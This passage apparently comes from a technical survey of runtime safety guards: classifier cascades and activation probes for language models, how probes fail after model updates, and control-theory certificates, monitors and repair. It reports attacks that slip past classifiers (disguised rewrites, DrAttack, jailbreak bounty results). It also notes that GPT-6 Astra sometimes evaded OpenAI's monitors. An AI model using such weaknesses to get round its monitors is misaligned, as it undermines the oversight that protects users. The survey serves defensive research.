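Red-teaming is an offline cost for both a cheap system and a large classifier that checks everything, so the break-even point depends on how much extra testing the cheap system needs. Suppose the extra testing costs $200,000 and the large classifier costs a tenth of a cent per exchange. A nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% of exchanges to the large classifier saves 94.5% of the classifier's cost, which covers the extra testing after about 212 million exchanges. A service with ten million exchanges a day reaches that number in three weeks, but one with ten thousand a day would need 58 years. A small developer would probably do better to reuse a guard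 that someone else has already tested.

Cunningham and colleagues report that both classifier errors and bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, so red-teamers have to test the complete system as well as the model.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has also put probes into its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The probes checked only prompts, not responses.

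The main difficulty was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appeared beside or within much ordinary code. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can't detect such a request. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 other tokens score −1, the average is still −0.999.

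The windowed probe in the table addresses this problem by calculating a weighted average for every window of ten neighbouring tokens and using the highest one. The attention probe also uses a weighted average, but over the entire prompt.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
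| Linear probe with plain average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Windowed probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Using the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt contains many tokens that could trigger a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked well, but it took 22 times as much computation as training on short ones, so a better probe design saved a lot of offline computation.

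Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with two thresholds. It passes prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring exchange to the second stage. Flagging the highest-scoring prompts without a second check saves more computation, but leaves any false alarms among them uncorrected.

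The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower overall error than Flash on its own, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The uncertainty is large, though, and the ranking of the best designs may not be reliable.

Both the probes and the language models missed many attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. The windowed probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the guard. Their results are much less favourable than Anthropic's, but the two can't be compared directly because the topics, attacks and definitions of success differ.

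### Routing flagged requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged, in place of the usual refusal. The flagged requests involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation. The system tells users when it switches models, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

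A more useful fallback reduces the harm from false alarms, so developers can block more requests. Suppose that letting a harmful request through is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The guard should then block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If an answer from the weaker model is only a tenth as bad for an innocent user as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Anthropic set its classifiers cautiously, and at first they diverted almost all questions about biology.

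This reasoning holds only if the weaker model can't give the same dangerous help. By August 2026, the fallback for biology was a newer model, Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable of giving such help than Fable 5. Someone has to check this again each time the fallback changes.

More capable models can require stricter safeguards. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because the model had become better at cybersecurity tasks. The updated classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

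Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, in a public reward programme, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most requests in a domain. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can respond before anyone uses them widely. Its pricing may help. According to an Anthropic support page, users pay for some requests that the classifiers block before any answer appears, and the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

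Switching models can make a system harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The problem is worse if users don't know about the restriction. Anthropic at first covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, but Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch that the company had reversed this policy following a backlash. Users can now also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

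OpenAI uses similar classifiers but responds differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, two of them have classifiers that monitor activations while the model writes. If they predict harmful content, the system pauses the response while a separate check determines whether it may continue. Each conversation is also screened for cybersecurity and biology topics, and those that match go to a second model trained to reason about safety. Topics are easier to recognise than harmful intent, but this design also sends harmless questions about them to the second model.

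Some deployed monitoring takes more compute than a lightweight first stage. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company asked it to.

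## How a precomputed check becomes invalid, and how to detect it

The result of an offline phase depends on facts that may change once the system is running. Five kinds of change matter most:

- Developers retrain, fine-tune or replace the guarded model or policy.
- The physical dynamics change, for example because brakes wear or a vehicle carries a heavier load.
- Someone changes the rules or the forbidden states, such as by closing a corridor to robots.
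- The inputs change, as when users start sending much longer prompts.
- Adversaries learn what the guard misses and exploit it.

A guard stays valid after a change if its offline phase didn't rely on what changed. A control barrier function, for example, stays valid under a new policy but not under new equations of motion.

| Guard | New model or policy | New dynamics | New rules or forbidden states | Changed inputs | Adaptive adversary |
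|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Valid: it limits any proposed input | Invalid: its condition contains the old equations | Invalid: the safe set depends on the forbidden states | Valid if sensors still measure the state correctly | Valid if the attack stays within the assumed disturbances |
| Certificate for one controller | Invalid: the proof covers only that controller | Invalid: the proof covers only the old motion | Invalid: the proof covers only the old forbidden states | As above | As above |
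| Shield | Valid: it lists safe actions for any policy | Invalid: its model predicts the wrong next states | Invalid: the winning region changes | Valid if the model includes the state and sensors identify it | Valid against moves that the model allows |
| Proven rules for tool calls | Valid: they apply to the action itself | Invalid if a new tool has effects that the rules omit | Invalid until someone rewrites the rules and proofs | Valid if the rules receive correct values | Vulnerable to forged records and untracked actions |
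| Text classifier | Usually valid: it reads only text | Not applicable | Needs new labels and usually retraining | Error rate may rise | Measured error rate no longer applies |
| Probe | Doubtful: it reads one model's activations | Not applicable | Needs new labels and retraining | Error rate may rise | Measured error rate no longer applies |

"Invalid" here means the guarantee no longer applies. The guard may still block most unsafe actions, and a favourable change such as better brakes only makes it more conservative. Adversaries, however, can make a rare error common by repeating any harmful prompt that a classifier misses.

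### The wet road

Suppose rain reduces the car's braking rate b from 8 to 4 m/s², but the guard's formula still uses 8. When the car is 40 metres from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the guard calculates a stopping distance of 25 metres and accepts the state with 15 metres to spare. The car actually needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80, or about 9 m/s (32 km/h).

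But if the primary controller holds the car's speed constant and the guard runs every tenth of a second, the guard doesn't brake until the car is 26 metres from the obstacle. The car then hits it at about 14 m/s (50 km/h).

The guard's calculations do not reveal the problem, because they use only distance and speed. The first evidence appears when the car brakes. On a dry road, the barrier function h = d − v²/16 stays constant under full braking. On the wet road at 20 m/s, it falls at 10 metres per second, because the car covers 20 metres per second while its calculated stopping distance shrinks by only 10. A detector can look for such discrepancies, but a cruising car produces the same readings on wet and dry roads. To detect the change sooner, engineers would need a separate source, such as a rain sensor or a brief brake test.

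### Verifying only the region ahead

Some certificates were never valid, and nobody knows because full verification takes too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead verify a neural certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system could reach soon. This can save much computation, because the system's path passes through only a tiny part of the state space.

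At each step, their monitor does the following:

1. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed lookahead time. This requires limits on the control inputs, such as the maximum thrust, but no access to the policy.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor stops there until the next step.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for the certificate's boundary, where the function equals zero.
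4. It verifies the certificate's conditions there. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, so each such piece of the boundary requires only a set of linear inequalities. The monitor then moves on to neighbouring pieces within the region.
5. If any piece fails, the system switches to its fallback.

The monitor must warn early enough for the fallback to work. If it reads the state every ε seconds and must warn h seconds ahead, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε. The 2ε covers the interval in which the check runs and the following interval, until the next result is ready. For a car that takes 2.5 seconds to stop and runs the monitor every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.7 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound if it meets this deadline and its predicted region contains every reachable state.

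The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Full verification took 50 and 253 seconds for two small networks, and timed out after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead, and it found violations in the eight-layer network.

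A monitor that looks only a short way ahead finds few errors. In another network, which had failed full verification, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds and in 181 with 20 seconds. The short lookahead may still be enough for safety, since a certificate only has to hold where the system actually goes. The timing results are averages, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the boundary, where there are more pieces to verify.

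This monitor would not detect the wet road either, because it predicts the region from a model of the system. If the model assumes b = 8, the monitor verifies the certificate for a car braking on a dry road. Even if the monitor did detect the wet road, a warning 2.5 seconds ahead would come too late, because the car takes 5 seconds to stop there.

### Betting against the certificate

To detect a change in the dynamics, a monitor must compare the certificate with how the system actually moves. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with random disturbances.

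Their certificate B uses the opposite sign from h, so lower values are safer. B must never be negative and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, its average value at the next step must be no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at x₀ has at most a B(x₀) chance of ever becoming unsafe. B can rise by chance even when the certificate is valid, so a single rise is weak evidence that the certificate is invalid, and the monitor has to check whether B rises too much over many steps.

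It does so by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with evidence M = 1 and, after each step, multiplies M by

1 + λδ

where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before it observes the change. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm.

With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. If λ is 10 and B rises by 0.01 at every step, each factor is 1.1. M is 19.2 after 31 steps and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm comes at step 32. If B alternately rises and falls by 0.01, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9. Their product is 0.99, so M shrinks by 1% every two steps.

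The false-alarm bound follows from a short argument:

- If the certificate is valid, the average δ is zero or negative, whatever has happened so far. The monitor chose λ in advance and λ is never negative, so the average factor is at most 1.
- M therefore doesn't grow on average. Suppose the monitor stops at the first alarm, or at the end of the run if there is none. The average value of M when it stops is at most 1.
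- M is never negative, and it is at least 1/α at an alarm. If the probability of an alarm is p, the average of M at stopping must be at least p/α.
- So p/α ≤ 1, and p ≤ α.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, even though the monitor decides after every step whether to raise an alarm. This is why the method is called *anytime-valid*. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated at each of 400 steps, could raise a false alarm in far more than 5% of runs. But the bound applies to each run separately, so with a 5% bound, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day could still average 50 false alarms a day.

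M must also stay nonnegative for the argument to hold, which limits the size of the bets. A λ of 10 is allowed only if B can't fall by more than 0.1 in one step. Cao and colleagues don't assume a limit like this on B's drops, so they rely on the fact that B can't fall below zero and cap λ at 1/B. The cap makes the monitor less sensitive when B is already high. If B only rises, M can't exceed the ratio of B's current value to its starting value. A rise from 0.2 to 1 would produce evidence of at most 5, well short of 20, and the system might already be unsafe by then.

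The monitor sets λ, up to the cap, by dividing the sum of past changes in B by the sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. If the result is negative, it sets λ to zero. The monitor therefore bets more when B rises persistently and avoids losing evidence while B falls.

### What the alarms detect

Cao and colleagues tested the false-alarm bound on one system with a valid certificate, running 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states. Even from the worst starting state, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.9% of runs, below the 5% limit.

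A test on a simulated oscillator started with a valid certificate and added a disturbance from step 100 onward. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but none of the runs became unsafe. These were not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the disturbance had made the certificate invalid. For a third system, the certificate was wrong from the beginning, and 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping the system at each alarm reduced this to 23%.

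Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46.11%). When alarms were set to lock the arm's brakes, this fell to 19 (10.56%). Evaluating the certificate and updating the evidence took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

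This test used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, starting at about 3.7 and rising to 10, which raises the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm. The arm left the workspace in 19 of the faulty runs, compared with 40 under a constant threshold of 10. Stopping the arm reduced the number of completed tasks only from 12 to 10, mainly because the faults had already prevented most tasks from being completed.

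The alarm sometimes came well before the arm would have left the workspace. In one run, it came at step 154, and the arm would have left at step 206. In other runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor tests whether the certificate's assumption still holds and doesn't predict danger. A system can move towards an unsafe state without triggering an alarm if its movements remain statistically consistent with the certificate.

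This method is therefore poorly suited to sudden changes. With λ = 10, a single rise of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by only 6. In the wet-road example, a car that brakes at once reaches the obstacle after about 2.8 seconds, or 27 readings at ten per second. A monitor that needed 32 readings would raise its alarm after the crash. The method works better for gradual changes such as brake wear, where evidence from one trip can help prevent a crash on the next.

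### Probes after a model update

For probes, the most obvious risk is an update to the model whose activations they read. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the updated versions. The main measure was *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

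Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. In about 14% of cases, fine-tuning left AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. New probes trained on the updated models regained nearly all of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant information within the activations rather than erased it.

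A probe can also stop working as intended while its AUROC stays high, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank prompts, not on the threshold. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of those prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

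Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that such shifts are common. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the share flagged after public updates to the models. The share at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911 in that test, and none of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a damaged probe.

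Only one update, between two chat versions of Mistral 7B, made the probe flag far fewer harmless prompts. It also reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%. Users would be unlikely to complain about missed harmful prompts, so developers might not notice the problem. Most of the increases in flagged harmless prompts came from replacing a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than many updates to a deployed chatbot.

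Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores. The developer then uses a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation to estimate the share of scores above the threshold. If the estimate is at least double, or at most half, its value before the update, the check raises an alarm. In the example above, the new mean is 1 and the estimate rises from 1% to 9%, so the check raises an alarm.

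In the first phase of the experiments, this check detected 92% of the cases in which the share had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected only 2% of the damaged cases. But the check uses only harmless prompts, so it could miss an update that changes only the scores of harmful prompts.

### Moving a probe to a different model

A standard probe trained on one model is useless on an unrelated model, because the same position in the activations means something different there. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that standard probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer.

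Their alternative describes each prompt or response by its angles to a few hundred fixed examples, called *anchors*. The angle between two lists of activations u and v is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

Suppose a prompt in one model is 20 degrees from the first anchor and 80 from the second. If a new model organises similar texts in a similar way, the angles there should be roughly the same, even though the activations differ. A probe trained on angles can then run unchanged on the new model. The developer only has to run the anchors through that model once, without labelling anything.

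Bakker and Louizos chose which probe to transfer by testing each candidate on other models for which they had labels. The chosen probes kept an average of 85–99% of their above-chance AUROC, depending on the task. For detecting unsafe responses, AUROC after transfer was 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.95 for an anchored probe trained on the target model. On another dataset, it was 0.84, compared with 0.88.

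Some transfers failed badly. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred probe's AUROC for unsafe responses was only 0.58 and 0.67 on the two datasets. The 0.58 figure is very uncertain because newer models gave few unsafe responses. For predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.52. Probes trained directly on GPT-OSS-20B reached almost 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probe didn't detect it.

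Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos fixed the false-alarm rate at 10%, which is 100 times the rate Anthropic allowed when testing its own probe. A developer who moves a probe to a new model would therefore still need labelled examples from that model to check whether the probe works.

Another way to make a guard portable is to use the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) use one model offline to select the 500 tokens whose probabilities of starting a response differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. They also store a set of harmful prompts for comparison. At runtime, the guard blocks a prompt if its probabilities for these tokens are close to those of the stored prompts.

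A program translates the chosen tokens into each new model's vocabulary, and the guard calculates the stored prompts' probabilities for that model. With the same offline settings on six open models, the method had the lowest or nearly the lowest average rate of harmful answers among the defences tested against five kinds of attack. It relies on the models having had similar safety training, so it may not transfer to a model without it.

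### Classifiers on changed inputs

Text classifiers are easier to reuse with a new model, but their accuracy still depends on the inputs. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained the same guard on three datasets and tested each version on all three, using F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. On every test, the version trained on matching data scored highest, at 84 to 89 out of 100. The other versions scored about 6 to 15 points lower, although all three datasets concerned harmful prompts to chatbots.

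A guard can also catch every prompt from some unfamiliar attacks and none from others. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a lightweight classifier on three kinds of attack that were not in its training data, using one threshold for all three. The classifier caught all 60 prompts disguised with meaningless strings and all 100 in Base64, a simple encoding that the system decoded first. It caught none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, which restructures harmful requests. It classified most of these as safe with high confidence, scoring them only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 would still have missed most of them.

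Larger models have the same problem. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used as a classifier, missed 11% of short cyberattack requests but 55% of those in very long prompts. A guard model's accuracy can also depend on the instructions developers give it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models and found that a generic instruction reduced the accuracy of one, ShieldGemma-2B, to 48.6%, 20.7 points below its best result. Some other guards responded to attacks by writing the harmful content instead of classifying it. The study recommends testing guards on new adversarial prompts rather than relying on published scores.

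A second model can sometimes detect these errors at runtime. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that predict whether a guard's verdict is correct, using data from a source new to them. Language models given examples in their prompts were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that trusts every verdict. A small network, which needs less compute, improved on the baseline by 14 points for the guard Granite Guardian but only 1 point for GPT-OSS. The gains were generally smaller for more accurate guards, so this kind of detector may add little to the best ones.

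## Repairing a guard without repeating all the offline work

Once an alarm shows that a guard no longer fits its operating conditions, engineers have to repair it. The repair effort, C_r, can be as large as the effort of the original analysis, but in practice it is often much smaller because most of the old analysis still holds.

### Preparing for a family of conditions

The formula v²/(2b) already covers every braking rate. For systems without such a formula, engineers can train a neural network that takes the conditions as input and returns a certificate.

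Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, avoid repeating all the offline work for a simulated car that plans two seconds ahead. Each plan needs its own barrier certificate, which bounds where the car could go. Offline, a certificate-training tool called Fossil produced 5,414 valid certificates for different speeds, headings and turning rates. Each certificate is a quadratic polynomial, so a short list of coefficients describes it. A neural network then learned to predict those coefficients from the speed, heading and turning rate.

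One set of conditions can have many valid certificates with very different coefficients, which makes the pattern hard to learn. Abate and colleagues changed the conditions gradually and started each search from the previous certificate, so that similar conditions tended to get similar coefficients. Because a certificate for a left turn is the mirror image of one for a right turn, they needed training data for only one direction.

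At runtime, the network proposes a certificate and a logic solver checks it, all in less than 0.7 seconds. The check prevents a network error from making the system accept an invalid certificate. When Fossil searched for each certificate from scratch, it met the two-second deadline in 78 of 100 cases, and in three cases it found nothing within 200 seconds. With the trained network, the success rate rose to 99%.

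The offline phase took 10 hours on a laptop. Fossil averaged 12.9 seconds per case, so the network saves about 12.2 seconds per certificate and makes up the 10 hours after about 2,950 certificates. At one certificate every two seconds, that takes 1.6 hours of driving.

If the solver rejects a certificate, a safer controller takes over. If that controller's plan also fails the check, the car stops. The guarantee holds only while the car stays within a region that the program estimates from simulations. It also covers only the kinds of change the engineers planned for, which don't include a slippery road.

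### Restarting from the old solution

If engineers haven't prepared for a change, they can still reuse the old value function V. The grid method normally begins with V = c, the current distance from failure, but a *warm start* begins with the old V.

The table shows the values for the braking car at 40 metres and 20 m/s. In the first case, rain reduces b from 8 to 4 m/s². In the second, the road dries and b returns to 8.

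| Time covered by the steps | Wet road, fresh start | Wet road, warm start | Drying road, fresh start | Drying road, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 15 m | 40 m | −10 m |
| 1 s | 22 m | 6 m | 24 m | 6 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | −1 m | 16 m | 14 m |
| Final value | −10 m | −10 m | 15 m | 15 m |

On the wet road, the warm start is closer to the final value from the beginning, but it stays positive until the steps cover about 1.8 seconds. A guard that used it before then would accept a state from which the car can't stop. On the drying road, the warm start approaches the final value from below, so every intermediate result is safe to use.

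Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues prove in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) that this pattern is general. The final result is never higher than the true V, whatever function the computation starts from, so it is either exact or conservative. If conditions have become worse, for example through new obstacles, weaker controls or stronger disturbances, the final result is exact, but the intermediate results are too optimistic. If conditions have improved, the intermediate results are safe, but the final one may stay conservative. In their experiments, it was usually exact.

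They report that warm starts were 1.6 times faster than fresh computations. This matches the average for the four examples in which conditions got worse, including one with a speed-up of 2.8. The average over all eight examples is only about 1.2, and the warm start was slower in two of the examples in which conditions improved. For a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables, which became heavier and met stronger wind, the warm start reduced the computation time from 3.7 to 2.8 hours.

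Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, cut the time for a similar update to minutes. They split the quadcopter's model into three parts with at most four variables each, and solved each part on a coarse grid before refining it. With the model split, a fresh computation took 3.1 hours, a warm start took 22 minutes, and a warm start with the coarse grid took 2 minutes. The warm start alone was 8.5 times faster than a fresh computation here, so its benefit evidently depends heavily on the problem.

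### Updating the value function during operation

Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, go further and update V continuously while a robot moves. The safety filter runs 50 times per second with the latest version of V, while a parallel program updates V one to five times per second. They present three methods:

- refineCBF updates every grid point and lets values rise or fall. The result is safe once the values stop changing, but until then the supposed safe set can grow to include unsafe states.
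- SafeAdapt-refineCBF at first only lowers values, until some controller can keep the robot inside the remaining set. It then lets the set grow again.
- HJ-Patch also only lowers values, and it updates only points near the boundary of the safe set that may still need to change. This takes less computation, but the safe set can never grow, so the guard stays needlessly conservative if conditions improve.

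For the last two methods, Tonkens and colleagues prove that the set of states wrongly classified as safe never grows from one update to the next, as long as conditions don't change again. The robot may still be unsafe during the repair, because it may already be in one of those states when conditions change.

In simulation, a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove. Recomputing V from scratch was too slow to prevent collisions. refineCBF was fast enough on a graphics processor but not on an ordinary processor. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on the ordinary processor.

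A real quadcopter using refineCBF avoided a previously hidden obstacle in all ten trials, and the values settled in under two seconds after each detection. With SafeAdapt-refineCBF, it got through a passage with a strong fan in nine of ten trials. A version that ignored the changes failed every time.

Sensing was easier in these tests than it would be outside a laboratory. Motion-capture cameras tracked the drone, the researchers simulated its obstacle and wind sensors, and they measured the limits of the fan's wind beforehand. The methods also need an accurate model of the robot, and the grid restricted these experiments to four state variables.

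### Repairing only the region around an obstacle

A new obstacle usually affects only a small part of the state space. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle.

Their certificate B has the opposite sign from h, so negative values are safe. From any safe state, its value at the next step must be at most λ times its current value, where λ is between 0 and 1. A system that starts with B at or below zero therefore keeps it there. The repair has five steps:

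1. A program draws a box that extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side. For an obstacle between 2 and 3 metres, the box runs from 0 to 5.
2. The program keeps the old certificate network except for its last layer, which calculates a weighted sum. With the controller fixed, each condition on the certificate is a linear inequality in these weights. The program writes the inequalities for a grid of states, adding a margin that covers the states in between. It then uses linear programming to look for weights that satisfy them all.
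3. If there are no such weights, the program adjusts the controller inside the box to reduce the total violation and solves for the weights again. It repeats this until the violation is zero or a time limit expires.
4. If the time limit expires, the program retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only for the box.
5. The program checks that the old and new certificates are compatible where the system enters and leaves the box.

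The last step is necessary because two certificates that are each valid in their own region don't automatically prove that the whole system is safe. When the system crosses the border, the new certificate's value must be low enough compared with the old one's. The program uses reachability analysis to find the possible crossings, then checks that

α × (highest new value just after entry) ≤ λ × (lowest old value just before entry)

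and that a similar condition holds on the way out. Here α is a positive number that rescales the new certificate, which doesn't affect its validity inside the box.

For example, suppose λ is 0.5 for both certificates, the lowest old value before entry is −2, and the highest new value after entry is −0.1. Then α must be at least 10. If the lowest new value before leaving is −0.3 and the highest old value after leaving is −3, the exit condition is −3 ≤ α × 0.5 × (−0.3). This limits α to at most 20, so any value from 10 to 20 works. If the old value after leaving could be as high as −1, α could be at most 6.7 and the check would fail. The program can then try a larger box.

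### How much local repair saves

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated control problems, adding five obstacles to each, one at a time. All 20 repairs succeeded, and 15 needed only the linear program. The table gives times in seconds.

| Problem | Original certificate | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, fifth obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 617 | 1,516 | 68 | 15 |
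| B2 | 685 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 796 | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | over 7,200 | 932 | 84 |

Full retraining succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. In those three, local repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, which gives the reported average of 17.3. In each of the other 17, local repair was at least 7.7 times faster than the two hours already spent on retraining.

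The first repair took 7–74% as long as creating the original certificate. Each later repair started from the most recently repaired certificate, and the fifth took 2–7% as long as creating the original. For the mountain car and the pendulum, adjusting the original certificate never worked within the time limit, with or without changes to the controller. An engineer who estimates C_r from a typical repair may therefore badly underestimate it for the first repair.

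After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Part of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the system now has to go around the obstacles.

Lv and colleagues also compared the method with a shield that checks and corrects actions at runtime. On B1 with three obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, while the shield took 573 seconds over 200 runs. With one obstacle, the shield's total time equals the repair's after 50 to 133 runs, depending on the problem, if the shield takes the same time in each run. Repair is therefore better than the shield for an obstacle that stays, such as a rockfall in a mine, but worse for one that soon disappears, such as a parked vehicle.

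The guarantee assumes that the robot has detected the obstacle and that the model of the robot's movements is still correct, so the method wouldn't help on the wet road. It also assumes that the system can't step directly from one repaired box into another. If obstacles are too close together to rule this out, engineers can treat them as one larger obstacle.

### Retraining on recorded violations

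Engineers who don't know the system's equations can't prove that a repair is correct, but they can learn from failures. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) run the system with a monitor that records every state that is unsafe or breaks one of the certificate's conditions. They then retrain the controller and the certificate on these states, and repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

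Monitoring the certificate can reveal a problem before an accident. One of its conditions is ḣ + h ≥ 0, and the monitor estimates ḣ from two successive readings. If the car on the wet road brakes at once, h starts at 15 and falls at about 10 metres per second, so the condition holds at first. With ten readings per second, the monitor detects a violation after 0.8 seconds, about two seconds before the crash. A second version of the monitor estimates the time until a violation and warns if it is too short.

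This method improved the safety of controllers on two simulated tasks. But finding no more violations in the recorded runs is much weaker evidence of safety than the proofs behind local repair. Noisy sensors could also make the monitor report false violations, because it reacts to individual readings.

Developers of language-model guards also have to learn from failures, since they have no proof to repair. Anthropic spent several weeks revising Fable 5's biology classifier, but this is only a rough guide to how quickly a developer could respond to a new attack, because the revision was meant to reduce false alarms.

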